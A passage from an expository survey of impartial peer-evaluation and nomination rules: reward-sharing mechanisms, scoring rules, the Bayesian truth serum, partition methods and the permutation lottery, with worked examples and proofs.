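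A single extreme report can do much more damage. Two low contributors in the 24-point groups each reported that the other low contributor in the group deserved 50 times as much as the top contributor. Gantner and Kerschbamer left these two reports out of their averages. If the other two partners report in proportion to points, such a report cuts the top contributor's payment from about 10.3 points to less than half a point and leaves a fifth of the sum unpaid. The person who sends it still gets 6.9 points.

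The best evidence that impartiality itself matters comes from comparing the same people's reports under different rules. In the 36-point groups, low contributors assigned the top contributor considerably less under the greed rule than they had called fair in the unpaid question, which is the manipulation in Ana's example. Under the impartial rule, where this manipulation would have gained them nothing, their reports stayed close to their earlier answers. Medium and high contributors in these groups departed from their earlier answers under the impartial rule, but towards proportionality.

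The averaging rule always pays out the full sum, but it rewards selfish claims. About a quarter of participants claimed the whole sum, and the rest claimed more than they had called fair. Suppose Ana claims all 60 points while Ben and Cleo each propose an equal split. Ana gets a third of $60 + 20 + 20$, or about 33 points, while Ben and Cleo get about 13 each, less than the 20 they proposed for everyone.

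### Which rules people thought fair

Participants first ranked the rules as procedures, before they knew their earnings, and later ranked the divisions the rules had produced. The greed rule and the impartial rule ranked about equally in most comparisons, and both usually ranked above the own-claim rule. High contributors in the 60-point groups ranked the impartial rule higher after seeing the divisions, placing it first. Low contributors in the 36-point groups preferred the greed rule both times and ranked the impartial rule no higher than the own-claim rule. Every type of contributor ranked the averaging rule's divisions below those of the greed and impartial rules.

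Gantner and Kerschbamer conclude that the impartial rule deserves particular attention because it doesn't systematically disadvantage any type of partner and costs little. Their main reservation is that participants can't easily see how a report changes the payments. They also suspect that people liked the rule less because it didn't let them state their own claim.

The experiment shows that strangers with little at stake mostly report sensible ratios when they can't gain by doing otherwise. The largest sum that three people had to split was 15 euros. Nobody had a friend or colleague in the group or could arrange a side payment. Participants also saw their partners' points on the screen, so judging them took no effort and left little room for honest mistakes. Partners in a law firm have no such number to agree on. The unpaid question may also have encouraged sensible reports, since people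 who have just stated a fair division may want to be consistent. But having only three agents put the impartial rule at a disadvantage, because larger groups can use impartial rules that never leave money unpaid.

### Paying people to predict

An impartial rule relies on people to be honest even though they gain nothing by it. *Sharing a Reward Based on Peer Evaluations* (Carvalho and Larson, 2010) compares such a rule with one that pays for honesty.

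Their peer-evaluation mechanism is a form of Young's rule. Each of $n$ agents divides $1/n$ of the reward $V$ among the others by assigning them points. The mechanism is strategyproof and always pays out the whole reward, but like other impartial rules, it is open to bribes.

Under their peer-prediction mechanism, each agent instead reports how they think the group would grade each of the others on a scale from 0 to $M$. The mechanism works in three steps.

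1. It turns each prediction about Dan into an expected grade. The average of these is Dan's grade.
2. It checks Ana's prediction about Dan against the others' average expected grade for him, rounded to a whole number, and scores her accuracy. Her overall score is the average over everyone she judged.
3. It pays her for both her own grade and her score.

The accuracy score is

$$R(p, e) = 1 + 2p_e - \sum_k p_k^2,$$

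where $p_k$ is the probability Ana gives to grade $k$ and $e$ is the grade that comes up. This is a *strictly proper scoring rule*, which means that her expected score is highest only if she reports the probabilities she believes. To see why, let $q_k$ be her true beliefs. Her expected score is then

$$1 + \sum_k q_k^2 - \sum_k (p_k - q_k)^2 .$$

Only the last term depends on her report, and it is zero when $p = q$. Suppose Ana thinks Dan's rounded average has a 70 percent chance of being 2 and a 30 percent chance of being 1. Reporting this gives her an expected score of 1.58, while claiming to be certain of a 2 gives her 1.40.

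With $g_i$ as agent $i$'s grade and $s_i$ as her score, her payment is

$$f_i = \frac{V}{n} \cdot \frac{g_i + \alpha s_i}{M + 2\alpha},$$

where the constant $\alpha$ sets the weight of accuracy. Her report affects $s_i$ and therefore her own pay, so the mechanism is not impartial. In exchange, she has a positive reason to be truthful, provided the others are truthful too. Carvalho and Larson also prove that no pair can gain from a side payment for an inflated report if $\alpha > M(n-1)/2$.

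This protection limits how much the scheme can reward work. A grade is at most $M$ and a score at most 2, so nobody can get more than $V/n$, an equal share. When $\alpha$ is above the threshold, grades account for less than $1/n$ of that maximum. With five agents and 1,000 dollars, someone who did all the work gets at most 200 dollars, and less than 40 dollars of that is for the work. The organiser keeps whatever the agents don't earn.

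Truthful reporting is also not the only equilibrium. If everyone predicts with certainty that everyone else will get the top grade, all the predictions come true, and each agent gets the full $V/n$. No one can gain by deviating, and no one would earn more under honest reporting.

Another difficulty is that agents predict how often each grade would occur, but the mechanism scores their predictions against the average grade. Suppose everyone expects half the group to give Dan a 0 and half to give him a 2. The average is 1, so an honest prediction scores 0.5, while predicting that everyone will give him a 1 scores 2. The incentive works as intended only if agents understand that they are predicting the average.

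*Sharing Rewards Among Strangers Based on Peer Evaluations* (Carvalho and Larson, 2012) developed the approach for newly formed groups whose members don't know one another. *Inducing Honest Reporting Without Observing Outcomes* (Carvalho, Dimitrov and Larson, 2013) applied scoring rules to peer review, where there is also no later event to check an opinion against.

### A truth serum

When people are paid to agree with the group, someone who holds an unusual opinion, or who expects the others to be biased, earns more by reporting what she thinks they will say than by reporting her own opinion. Olckers and Walsh doubt that paying for truthful reports suits purely subjective judgements, since anyone can claim that her report is her true opinion.

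The Bayesian truth serum, which the psychologist Drazen Prelec published in 2004, addresses this problem by rewarding opinions that are more common than people predicted. Carvalho and Larson (2011), in *A Truth Serum for Sharing Rewards*, use it to divide money. Each agent grades every other agent from 1 to $M$ and also predicts what fraction of the group will give each grade. Apart from a small correction that keeps the logarithms finite, agent $i$'s score for judging agent $j$ is

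$$R_{ij} = \ln\frac{\bar x_k}{\bar y_k} + \sum_{l=1}^{M} \bar x_l \ln\frac{y_l}{\bar x_l}.$$

Here $k$ is the grade she gives, $\bar x_l$ is the fraction of the group that gives grade $l$, $y_l$ is her prediction of that fraction, and $\bar y_l$ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. The first term rewards her for giving a grade that is more common than the group predicted. If half the group gives it and the typical prediction was a quarter, the term is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. If the typical prediction was three quarters, it is about −0.41. The second term penalizes her for inaccurate predictions.

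The first term favours honesty because people treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Suppose a large group grades Dan 1 or 2, and everyone initially thinks it equally likely that 75 or 25 percent will give him a 2. Ana's impression is a 2, so she now thinks the higher figure is three times as likely as the lower. She expects 62.5 percent of the group to give him a 2, while colleagues whose impression is a 1 expect only 37.5 percent, so she thinks a 2 will probably be more common than the group as a whole predicts. If the others are truthful, her expected first term is about 0.10 for giving a 2 and −0.32 for giving a 1.

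An agent's payment is her share under a version of the peer-evaluation mechanism, plus $\alpha$ times her average score. The scores add up to zero apart from the effect of the correction, so the payments add up to the reward. But the scores can change the group's ranking of its members. In an example with six agents, 1,000 dollars and $\alpha = 100$, agents F and C are entitled to 192 and 170 dollars based on their grades. F predicted that most of the group would give B the low grade, but everyone gave B the high one. Because of this wrong prediction, F gets 171 dollars after the scores are added, less than C, who gets 179.

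Keeping $\alpha$ small limits such reversals but also weakens the incentive. To guarantee that nobody ends up owing money, Carvalho and Larson need

$$\alpha \le \frac{V}{2Mn\ln(M/\varepsilon)},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the size of the small correction. At this limit, the largest possible bonus for honesty is $1/(2M)$ of an average share, or 5 percent with ten grades. The guarantee covers very unlikely cases, though. In simulations with 100 honest agents, no payment was negative even when $\alpha$ was more than a thousand times the limit.

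The condition on group size is harder to meet. The proof requires so many agents that a single grade hardly changes the distribution, and all of them must start with the same beliefs. For $n$ agents, Carvalho and Larson suggest using at most $\sqrt{n-2}$ different grades, so six partners can use only two grades, and a ten-point scale needs at least 102 people. Carvalho and Larson leave collusion as an open problem.

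### Spliddit

Anyone can try an impartial division rule on Spliddit, a free website with tools for dividing rent, goods, and credit for a joint project. *Spliddit* (Goldman and Procaccia, 2014) describes the site at its launch. To divide credit, each participant distributes 100 percent among the others, and the website calculates everyone's share. The credit tool uses one of the exact rules of de Clippel and colleagues, with arithmetic means as aggregators, and therefore requires at least four participants.

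Goldman and Procaccia expected researchers to use the tool to decide the order of authors on a paper. They point out that this use breaks impartiality, because an author can move up the list by lowering a co-author's share. They still consider the tool reasonable for this purpose, though not ideal.

Shah (2017), in *Making the World Fairer*, reports that teachers also used it to grade students on group projects and companies used it to assign bonuses. He adds that impartiality gives participants an incentive to report truthfully. This overstates the case, because impartiality only removes a reason to lie. By then, people had used Spliddit for more than 35,000 divisions, including more than 25,000 for rent. Shah mentions research using the site's data on rent, goods and chores, but none on credit.

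Some firms put peer evaluations directly into a bonus formula. *Use and Design of Peer Evaluations for Bonus Allocations* reports that the company Agility Scales does this. At other firms, such as Goldman Sachs, managers consult the evaluations but set the bonuses themselves. If a manager compares colleagues' ratings, an employee may gain by giving a rival a low rating, which is the incentive that an impartial formula removes.

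Spliddit stopped working in 2022. On his website, Procaccia credits Nisarg Shah and Soroush Ebadian with restoring it. He mentions a much better algorithm for dividing chores, but no change to the credit tool. Spliddit was collecting data again by 2025, and *Fair Division Among Couples and Small Groups* (2025) uses its records on the division of goods up to 13 June of that year.

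## Choosing one winner without lotteries

A single prize is harder to award impartially than a sum of money, because a rule can't settle a close case by giving one contender slightly more than another. Holzman and Moulin study the simplest version of the problem, in which each agent must nominate one other agent and a *nomination rule* uses the ballots to pick exactly one winner without a lottery.

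A rule that always picks one winner without a lottery can't treat all agents alike, whether or not it is impartial. If the agents form a circle and each nominates the next, everyone is in the same position, yet someone has to win. Plurality rule handles this case with a tie-break. Most of Holzman and Moulin's impartial rules instead have a default agent, who wins when nobody else meets the rule's requirement.

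### Three rules with a default

The closest impartial relative of plurality rule is *plurality with default*. It ignores the default agent's ballot and compares agents in pairs. Each comparison also leaves out the ballots of the two people in it. Let $i^*$ be the default agent and $s_i(-j, i^*)$ the number of nominations agent $i$ gets when we don't count the ballots of $j$ and $i^*$. An agent $i$ other than the default wins if

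$$s_i(-j, i^*) > s_j(-i, i^*) \quad \text{for every } j \neq i.$$

If nobody passes this test, the default agent wins. Two agents can't both pass, since each would have to beat the other. The rule is impartial because it never counts Ana's ballot in a comparison that involves her, and it never counts the default agent's ballot at all.

Holzman and Moulin illustrate a flaw in this rule with a five-agent example. Let Eva be the default agent. Ana nominates Ben, Ben nominates Ana, Cleo nominates Ben and Dan nominates Ana. When Ana is compared with Ben, the rule does not count their nominations of each other, which leaves each with one nomination. Neither beats the other, so Eva wins, although none of the other four agents nominated her.

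If Cleo nominates Eva instead of Ben, Ana beats Ben one to zero and Eva two to one. Cleo and Dan have no nominations, so Ana wins, and Eva loses the prize because she gained a vote.

*Majority with default*, the rule from the earlier example of Eva's bribe, ignores the default agent's ballot and sets the threshold at $n/2$, rounded up, which was three votes in that example. The rule is *monotonic*, meaning that an extra nomination never makes a winner lose. In the example, Ana has only two votes whether Cleo nominates Ben or Eva, so Eva wins in both cases. More generally, a vote that moves to Eva can't help anyone else reach the threshold.

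The drawback of majority with default is that it favors Eva even more than plurality with default does. There are 256 ways to fill in the four ballots that count. By a direct count, Eva wins in 192 of them under plurality with default and in 240 under majority with default. She still has no say in the result and can still win without a single nomination.

*Majority with default-maker* gives Eva a say by making her nominee the default agent. An agent other than Eva and the default agent wins if they receive at least $\lceil n/2 \rceil$ nominations, not counting the default agent's ballot. If no one does, the default agent wins.

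This rule needs at least six agents, because in a group of five nobody could reach the threshold and Eva would choose the winner. Suppose Finn joins the group and Eva nominates Dan. If three of Ana, Ben, Cleo and Finn nominate the fourth, the fourth wins. Otherwise, Dan wins. The winner now always has at least one nomination, since Dan has Eva's.

However, Eva can never win, even if all five colleagues nominate her. The rule can't simply be amended to let her win with enough votes. Her nominee becomes the default, whose ballot isn't counted, so if Dan supported her, she would avoid nominating him to keep his vote. If the rule counted Dan's vote for her anyway, Dan could make himself the winner by withdrawing it.

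### The partition method

These rules give one agent an extreme role, either as a frequent winner with no say or as a powerful voter who can't win. In 2010, Moulin still listed as an open question whether a monotonic and impartial nomination rule could let everyone win and give everyone a say. Holzman and Moulin's *partition methods* do so for groups of seven or more.

1. Divide the group into two or more districts of at least three members each. Choose a default agent from a district with at least four.
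2. In each district, look for a *local winner*, someone with the nominations of more than half of the district's members. In the default agent's district, leave out her ballot and require more than half of the remaining ballots.
3. If there is no local winner anywhere, the default agent wins. If there is exactly one, that person wins.
4. If there are several, they become the candidates in a final. Everyone who is not a local winner votes in it, whatever their district, and the original nominations serve as the votes. The candidate with the most votes wins, and a fixed order of the districts breaks ties.

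Suppose ten people form three districts, with Eva as the default agent.

| District | Nominations | Local winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana: Dan. Ben: Ana. Cleo: Ana. Eva: Dan. | Ana, with 2 of the 3 ballots that count |
| 2 | Dan: Ivan. Finn: Dan. Gita: Dan. | Dan, with 2 of 3 |
| 3 | Hana: Ivan. Ivan: Ana. Jo: Ana. | None, since Ivan has only 1 of 3 |

Ana and Dan go to the final, and the other eight vote. Ben, Cleo, Ivan and Jo support Ana, while Eva, Finn and Gita support Dan. Hana nominated Ivan, which helps neither finalist, so Ana wins by four votes to three.

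Ana nominated Dan, her only serious rival. Under plurality rule this would have given each of them four nominations, and she might have lost on the tie-break. Under the partition method, her ballot makes no difference to her at any step:

- Ana is a local winner because of Ben's and Cleo's ballots.
- She can't create or remove a rival. Nobody else in her district can have a majority while she has one, and the local winners of other districts depend only on ballots from those districts.
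- She is a candidate in the final, so she doesn't vote in it.

The search for local winners has to leave out the default agent's ballot, because otherwise that ballot could affect whether the default agent wins. Suppose Cleo and Finn both nominate Jo instead. Ana and Dan then have one local nomination each, and Jo's new supporters are from other districts. There is no local winner, so Eva wins by default without any nominations. If her ballot counted in district 1, nominating Ana would make Ana a local winner and lose Eva the prize.

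A rule is impartial if no winner can lose by changing her own ballot. This condition also covers losers, because a loser who could win by changing her ballot could then lose by changing it back.

Partition methods are monotonic, and every agent can affect whether any given other agent wins in some situation. But a voter may be unable to shift the prize from one particular agent to another. Ben can't shift it from Dan to Finn, for example, because Dan can win only as the local winner of district 2, where Ben has no vote. Holzman and Moulin remove this limit in a second family of rules for 13 or more agents. These rules divide each district in two different ways, for example by age and by gender. A member of one district can then qualify with the votes of, say, all the young members of a second district and all the women of a third. Holzman and Moulin concede that these rules are too complex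 for practical use.

Partition methods work best when the districts follow people's areas of knowledge. Holzman and Moulin consider a scientific prize with one district for each field. They argue that people will often nominate someone from their own field, and that with many fields, at least one is very likely to have a local winner. If the ten people above instead nominated colleagues from the whole group at random, Eva would win by default about 86 percent of the time.

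Asking members for rankings helps because each district can then count every member's favourite within it. With random rankings, a district of three has a local winner three times out of four, so the chance that five such districts all lack one is below one in a thousand. Moulin notes that as a group grows and the districts stay small, this kind of rule almost always produces a local winner.

The need for local support can also defeat a very popular candidate. Suppose everyone in the group of ten except Hana nominates Jo, and Jo nominates Ben. Jo has eight of the nine possible nominations but only one from her own district, so Eva wins by default with no nominations. Hana alone has stopped Jo, and although this would take more than one person in larger districts, the method gives local colleagues a veto they don't have under plurality rule.

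### Why ballots can't be anonymous

Plurality rule with a fixed tie-break has *anonymous ballots*, meaning that the winner depends only on how many nominations each agent gets, not on who cast them. Olckers and Walsh value this property because it lets people nominate in private. The impartial rules above don't have it. To apply them, an organiser must know, for example, which ballot is the default agent's or which district each ballot is from.

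Holzman and Moulin prove that with anonymous ballots, the only impartial nomination rules are constant, meaning the same agent wins whatever anyone reports. Under an impartial rule, an agent's own ballot can't affect whether that agent wins. Anonymity requires the rule to treat all ballots the same way, so no other ballot can affect whether that agent wins either.

The full proof works with *scores*, the number of nominations each agent gets.

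1. Take two lists of scores that differ only because one nomination has moved from Ana to Ben. Cleo's score is the same in both. Choose a profile with the scores of the original list in which Cleo nominates Ana, and let her nominate Ben instead. This produces the scores of the other list. By impartiality, Cleo either wins at both profiles or loses at both. With anonymous ballots, the same is true of every other pair of profiles with these scores.
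2. A chain of such moves connects any two lists in which Cleo has the same score. Whether she wins therefore depends only on her own score, and the same holds for every other agent.
3. Now let everyone have exactly one nomination, and suppose Ana wins. By step 2, she wins whenever her score is one. If the rule isn't constant, someone else, say Ben, wins at some profile with some score $b$. Take a profile in which Ana's score is one and Ben's is $b$. Both would have to win, which is impossible.

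Step 1 has one exception. If everyone else nominates a fourth agent, Cleo must be nominating that agent and not Ana. The same conclusion then follows in two moves, through a list in which that agent has one fewer nomination.

The theorem assumes that someone always wins and that there is no lottery. *Symmetry and impartial lotteries* (Mackenzie, 2015) describes all the impartial rules that use ballots to determine a lottery and treat agents alike as voters.

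### Nominated by everyone or by no one

Holzman and Moulin consider another limitation more serious. They look at two modest requirements:

- *Positive unanimity*: an agent whom everyone else nominates always wins.
- *Negative unanimity*: an agent whom no one nominates never wins.

Their main theorem states that no impartial nomination rule satisfies both.

If agents could abstain, a short argument would rule out even a weaker form of negative unanimity, under which an agent without nominations can't win if someone else has one. Suppose nobody nominates anyone and Ana wins. If she then nominates Ben, impartiality requires that she still win, although Ben now has the only nomination. This argument doesn't apply when everyone must nominate someone, and the proof is much harder. The four-agent case contains the main ideas.

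Suppose an impartial rule for Ana, Ben, Cleo and Dan satisfies both requirements. It may favour some agents over others, for example through a tie-break. To remove such differences, take a profile, rename the four agents, apply the rule, and translate the winner back to the old names. There are 24 ways to rename four agents. The fraction of them in which Ana wins is her probability of winning under a new, averaged rule:

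$$\bar f_i(m) = \frac{1}{24} \sum_{\sigma} f_{\sigma(i)}(m^\sigma).$$

Here $\sigma$ runs over the 24 renamings, $m^\sigma$ is the renamed profile, and $f_{\sigma(i)}$ is 1 if agent $i$ wins under her new name and 0 otherwise.

The averaged rule is a lottery that treats all agents alike. It is still impartial, since Ana's ballot doesn't affect whether she wins under any of the renamings. An agent with no nominations still never wins, and an agent whom everyone else nominates always wins.

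Four profiles are enough to produce a contradiction.

| Profile | Ana nominates | Ben nominates | Cleo nominates | Dan nominates | Probability of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Cleo | Dan | Ben | Ana | ¼ each |
| B | Ben | Ana | Ben | Ana | Ana ½, Ben ½ |
| C | Cleo | Ana | Ben | Ana | Ana ½, Ben ¼, Cleo ¼ |
| D | Cleo | Ana | Ana | Ana | Ana ¾, Cleo ¼ |

1. In profile A, the nominations form a circle, so everyone is in the same position and has a chance of $1/4$.
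2. In profile B, Cleo and Dan have no nominations and can't win. Ana and Ben are in the same position, so each has a chance of $1/2$.
3. Ben can turn profile A into profile C by nominating Ana instead of Dan. By impartiality, his chance in C is still $1/4$. Ana can turn B into C by nominating Cleo instead of Ben, so her chance in C is still $1/2$. Dan has no nominations in C, which leaves $1/4$ for Cleo.
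4. Cleo can turn profile C into profile D by nominating Ana instead of Ben, so her chance in D is $1/4$. Ben and Dan have no nominations there, so Ana's chance is $3/4$.

But in profile D, all three of the others nominate Ana, and positive unanimity requires her to win with probability one. So the original rule can't exist.

For $n$ agents, the same method gives a chance of exactly $(n-1)/n$ to an agent whom everyone else nominates. The general proof uses profiles in which $r$ agents nominate one another in a circle and everyone else nominates someone in the circle. All four profiles in the table have this form. Only members of the circle can win, so their chances add up to one. Renaming the agents doesn't change the chances, so a member's chance depends only on her position, meaning how many outsiders nominate her and each of the others in order around the circle. There are $\binom{n-1}{r-1}$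 possible positions, and the chances in them average $1/r$, so they add up to $\frac1n\binom nr$.

A member of the circle can also make it longer by one. To do so, she switches her nomination to an outsider who nominates her current nominee. By impartiality, her chance stays the same. This pairs each position in a circle of one length with a position in a circle one longer or one shorter. The only position without a partner is that of an agent whom everyone else nominates. If we add the totals for even lengths and subtract those for odd lengths, the paired chances cancel and only hers is left:

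$$\sum_{r=2}^{n} (-1)^r\, \frac1n \binom nr = \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

With four agents, the sum is $\frac64 - \frac44 + \frac14 = \frac34$, as in profile D.

### What each rule gives up

The theorem explains why every rule with a fixed default agent lets that agent win without support. The table shows what each rule gives up in groups large enough for it to work as intended.

| Rule | Impartial | Everyone's ballot can matter | Everyone can win | Monotonic | Positive unanimity | Negative unanimity |
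|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Plurality with default | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Majority with default | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority with default-maker | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Partition method | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

An impartial, monotonic rule that lets each person win at some profile must satisfy positive unanimity. If Ana wins at some profile and the others switch their nominations to her one at a time, monotonicity ensures that she still wins when everyone else nominates her. By impartiality, her own ballot doesn't affect this. By the theorem, the rule must then violate negative unanimity, so it sometimes gives the prize to someone nobody nominated.

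This conclusion depends on monotonicity. Holzman and Moulin construct an impartial rule for five or more agents under which every agent can win, every agent's nomination can affect the result, and no agent wins without being nominated. But under this rule, an extra nomination can make one particular agent lose. Suppose that agent is Eva, in a group of five. She wins when Dan nominates her and both Ana and Ben nominate Cleo, but she loses if Ben switches his nomination to her.

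The theorem also limits how close an impartial rule can come to plurality rule. A rule's *approximation ratio* is the smallest fraction of the highest score that its winner receives across all profiles. Cembrano and colleagues point out that no impartial rule without a lottery can have a ratio above $1/(n-1)$. Any such rule sometimes picks an agent with no nominations or rejects one with $n-1$, and in the second case only one nomination is left for the winner.

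Letting Eva alone choose the winner achieves this ratio, because her nominee always has at least one nomination. The partition method has a ratio of zero, because Eva can win with no nominations. By this measure, a dictatorship scores higher than a rule that gives everyone a say, which suggests that the ratio is a poor guide to rules without lotteries.

*Impartial Selection with Additive Guarantees via Iterated Deletion* therefore looks at the difference between the highest score and the winner's. Under majority with default, this gap is at most $n/2$, rounded up, so in a group of ten the winner can be up to five nominations behind. Under the partition method, the gap can reach eight, as in the example where Hana stops Jo. Although majority with default ignores Eva's ballot, it comes closer to plurality rule on this measure than the partition method does.

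The same paper proves a stronger impossibility for groups in which each agent may nominate any number of others. For any impartial rule that always picks a winner, there is a case in which all the others nominate one agent but the prize goes to someone with no nominations. More detailed ballots therefore don't solve the problem. To avoid this, *Impartial nomination correspondences* (Tamura and Ohseto, 2014) proposes awarding more than one prize. Cembrano and colleagues instead keep the number of prizes fixed and give the rule a prediction of who is most suitable.

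### Median rules on trees

Anonymous ballots and impartiality are compatible if the group restricts whom each agent may nominate. In Moulin's simplest example, everyone nominates someone more senior, and the most junior nominee wins. Ana wins if someone nominates her and nobody nominates anyone junior to her. Her own ballot always names someone senior to her, so it can't affect either condition. An organiser can pick the winner from the names on the ballots without knowing who cast each one.

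This rule distributes power very unevenly. The most junior agent can never win, but can give the prize to the next most junior whatever the others report, because nobody else may nominate anyone further down the order. The most senior agent has no one to nominate.

Moulin's *median rules* are more balanced. They place the agents on a tree, a network in which exactly one path connects any two agents. Removing an agent splits the rest of the tree into branches, and she may nominate only a member of the largest branch. If several branches tie for largest, the rule fixes one of them in advance. The winner is the median of the nominations, the agent whose removal leaves no branch with more than half of the nominations. There is always exactly one such agent when the number of agents is odd. When it is even, Moulin adds a fixed ballot.

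Suppose Cleo is linked to Ana, Ben and Dan, and Dan is also linked to Eva.

| Agent | May nominate | Nominates |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | Ben, Cleo, Dan, Eva | Eva |
| Ben | Ana, Cleo, Dan, Eva | Dan |
| Cleo | Dan, Eva | Eva |
| Dan | Ana, Ben, Cleo | Ana |
| Eva | Ana, Ben, Cleo, Dan | Cleo |

To find the median, we start at Cleo. The branch with Dan and Eva has three of the five nominations, so we move to Dan. From Dan, Eva's branch and the branch with Ana, Ben and Cleo have two nominations each. Neither has more than half, so Dan wins.

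Dan's ballot can't affect whether he wins. He may nominate Ana, Ben or Cleo, who are all in the same branch from his position, so his choice can't change how many nominations each branch has. The same argument applies to every agent, so the rule is impartial. It is also monotonic, and an agent wins if everyone who may nominate her does so.

But the winner may have few nominations, or even none. In the example, Dan wins with one nomination, although Eva has two. If Ana and Eva nominated Ben, Ben and Dan nominated Ana, and Cleo nominated Eva, then Cleo would win without any nominations, because she is between the others on the tree.

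The shape of the tree determines how unequal the restrictions are. In a group of seven, suppose one agent is linked to five others, and the sixth is linked to one of those five. The agent in the middle may choose from only two nominees, while everyone else may choose from five or six. If the seven instead form a line with a fork at one end, everyone may choose from at least three, but the total number of permitted nominations falls from 37 to 34. Holzman and Moulin didn't pursue median rules further, because the restrictions and the unequal treatment of agents limit where a group could use them.

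## Choosing one winner by lottery

A lottery can give each of two close rivals half a chance, so it can respond to ballots without handing the whole prize to one of them. To judge such rules, researchers use the approximation ratio from the previous section, but with the winner's expected number of nominations. Let $s_i(m)$ be the number of nominations agent $i$ gets at profile $m$, $f_i(m)$ her chance of winning, and $\Delta(m)$ the highest number anyone gets. A rule has a ratio of at least $\alpha$ if

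$$\sum_i f_i(m)\, s_i(m) \ge \alpha\, \Delta(m)$$

for every profile $m$. With a ratio of $1/2$, the winner has on average at least half as many nominations as the most popular agent, whatever the ballots. Alon and colleagues, who introduced this measure to peer selection, write it the other way up, so a ratio of $1/4$ is a four in their paper.

### Without a lottery, the ratio is zero

Alon and colleagues let each agent nominate any number of others or abstain. As the previous section showed, when agents can abstain, any impartial rule that always picks one winner without a lottery sometimes rejects the only agent with a nomination, so its ratio is zero.

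This problem remains even when there are many prizes. Alon and colleagues imagine a version of the television show *Survivor* in which members vote for people they trust and one member has to leave. They prove that no impartial rule without a lottery can guarantee that the only member with any votes stays. They also prove that the ratio is zero for any fixed number of winners $k$ smaller than $n$.

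Let Eva be an agent who loses when everyone abstains. We consider only the $2^{n-1}$ profiles in which Eva abstains and each other agent either nominates her or abstains.

1. If anyone nominates Eva, she is the only agent with a nomination, so a rule with a positive ratio must select her. She wins in $2^{n-1} - 1$ profiles, which is an odd number.
2. Pair each profile in which Ana nominates Eva with the one in which Ana abstains and the other ballots are the same. By impartiality, Ana wins in both or in neither, so she wins in an even number of profiles. The same is true of everyone else except Eva.
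3. Adding up all agents' wins therefore gives an odd number. But each profile has $k$ winners, so the total is $k \cdot 2^{n-1}$, which is even.

### Two random groups

The simplest good lottery divides the agents into voters and candidates by tossing a coin for each. The candidate with the most nominations from voters wins. Voters can't win and candidates' ballots don't count, so the rule is impartial for every result of the coin tosses.

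Its ratio is $1/4$. The most popular agent, who has $\Delta$ supporters, is a candidate with probability $1/2$. When she is, on average half of her supporters are voters, and the winner has at least as many nominations from voters as she does. So the winner's expected count is at least $\frac12 \cdot \frac{\Delta}{2} = \frac{\Delta}{4}$.

If Ana's nomination of Ben is the only one in a large group, the rule does no better than this. The nomination counts only if Ana is a voter and Ben is a candidate, which happens a quarter of the time.

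Fischer and Klimm show that this is the worst case. The guarantee rises to $3/8$ when the most popular agent has two nominations and to about 0.44 when she has ten. It can't rise above $1/2$ in large groups, because she is a voter half the time and the others may have no nominations.

### The permutation rule

Alon and colleagues conjectured that a ratio of $1/2$ was possible. They tried a rule that sets aside a random agent, then repeatedly sets aside the remaining agent with the fewest nominations from those already set aside, and gives the prize to the last agent left. They found a contrived example where the rule fails badly.

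Fischer and Klimm proved the conjecture with the *permutation rule*. It goes through the agents one at a time in random order, keeping one as the provisional winner.

1. The first agent becomes the provisional winner, with a count of zero.
2. For each later agent, count her nominations from agents earlier in the order, leaving out the provisional winner's ballot.
3. If this number is at least the provisional winner's count, the new agent takes over. Her own count then includes all nominations from earlier agents, even that of the person she replaced.
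4. Whoever is the provisional winner at the end gets the prize.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Eva nominate Cleo, Cleo nominates Dan, Dan nominates Ana, and the random order is Dan, Ana, Eva, Cleo, Ben.

| Agent considered | Provisional winner and count | New agent's nominations under step 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dan | None | – | Dan takes over with 0 |
| Ana | Dan, 0 | 0 | Ana takes over with 1, from Dan |
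| Eva | Ana, 1 | 0 | Ana stays |
| Cleo | Ana, 1 | 1, from Eva | Cleo takes over with 2, from Ana and Eva |
| Ben | Cleo, 2 | 0 | Cleo wins |

Ben comes last, so his ballot never counts. Cleo wins in 74 of the 120 possible orders, and someone with one nomination wins in the other 46. The winner has about 2.2 nominations on average, or 74 percent of Cleo's three.

The rule is impartial because it uses an agent's ballot only once she can no longer win. Step 2 leaves out the provisional winner's ballot because counting it could let her affect whether she wins. Suppose Eva had nominated Dan. When the rule reached Cleo, her only nomination from an earlier agent would be Ana's. If that nomination counted, Cleo would tie with Ana, replace her as provisional winner and win. Ana could have prevented this by nominating Dan.

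The proof that the ratio is at least $1/2$ uses an observation, which Cembrano and colleagues credit to Bousquet and colleagues (2014), that no one has more nominations from earlier agents than the winner does. When a new agent takes over, the provisional winner's count never falls. When she fails to take over, she is at least one nomination short, and counting the one ballot left out could at most make her equal. The most popular agent has $\Delta$ supporters, each equally likely to come before or after her, so on average $\Delta/2$ come before. The winner has at least as many nominations from earlier agents as she does, so the winner's expected count is at least $\Delta/2$.

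Considering agents one by one makes it hard to keep ballots private. Fischer and Klimm also describe a version that divides the agents into $g$ random groups and considers one group at a time, so the organiser can process each group's ballots together. This version's ratio is at least $(g-1)/(2g)$, or 45 percent for ten groups.

### Why no rule can beat one half

Suppose that Ana and Ben nominate each other and everyone else abstains. Their chances of winning add up to at most one, so one of them, say Ben, has a chance of at most $1/2$. If Ben withdraws his nomination, his chance stays the same by impartiality, but he is now the only agent with a nomination. The winner's expected count is then at most $1/2$, while the highest count is one. Therefore, no impartial rule can have a ratio above $1/2$.

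This argument needs abstentions and a nearly empty set of ballots, which are unlikely in a real vote. Fischer and Klimm show that if everyone must nominate at least one other agent, the permutation rule has a ratio between $7/12$ and $2/3$, and no impartial rule for four agents can exceed $11/16$. The $11/16$ bound follows from three profiles. As in the proof of Holzman and Moulin's theorem, averaging over all ways of renaming the agents lets us assume that the rule treats them alike.

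1. Ana and Ben nominate each other, and so do Cleo and Dan. Everyone is in the same position and has a chance of $1/4$.
2. Cleo nominates Ana and Ben instead of Dan. Her chance is still $1/4$. Ana and Ben are in the same position, so each has a chance of at most $3/8$.
3. Ana nominates Dan instead of Ben. Her chance is still at most $3/8$. She now has two nominations and everyone else has one, so the winner's expected count is at most $1 + \frac38 = \frac{11}{8}$, which is $11/16$ of Ana's two.

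For larger groups, the upper limit is $(3n-1)/(4n)$, which approaches $3/4$.

### One nomination each

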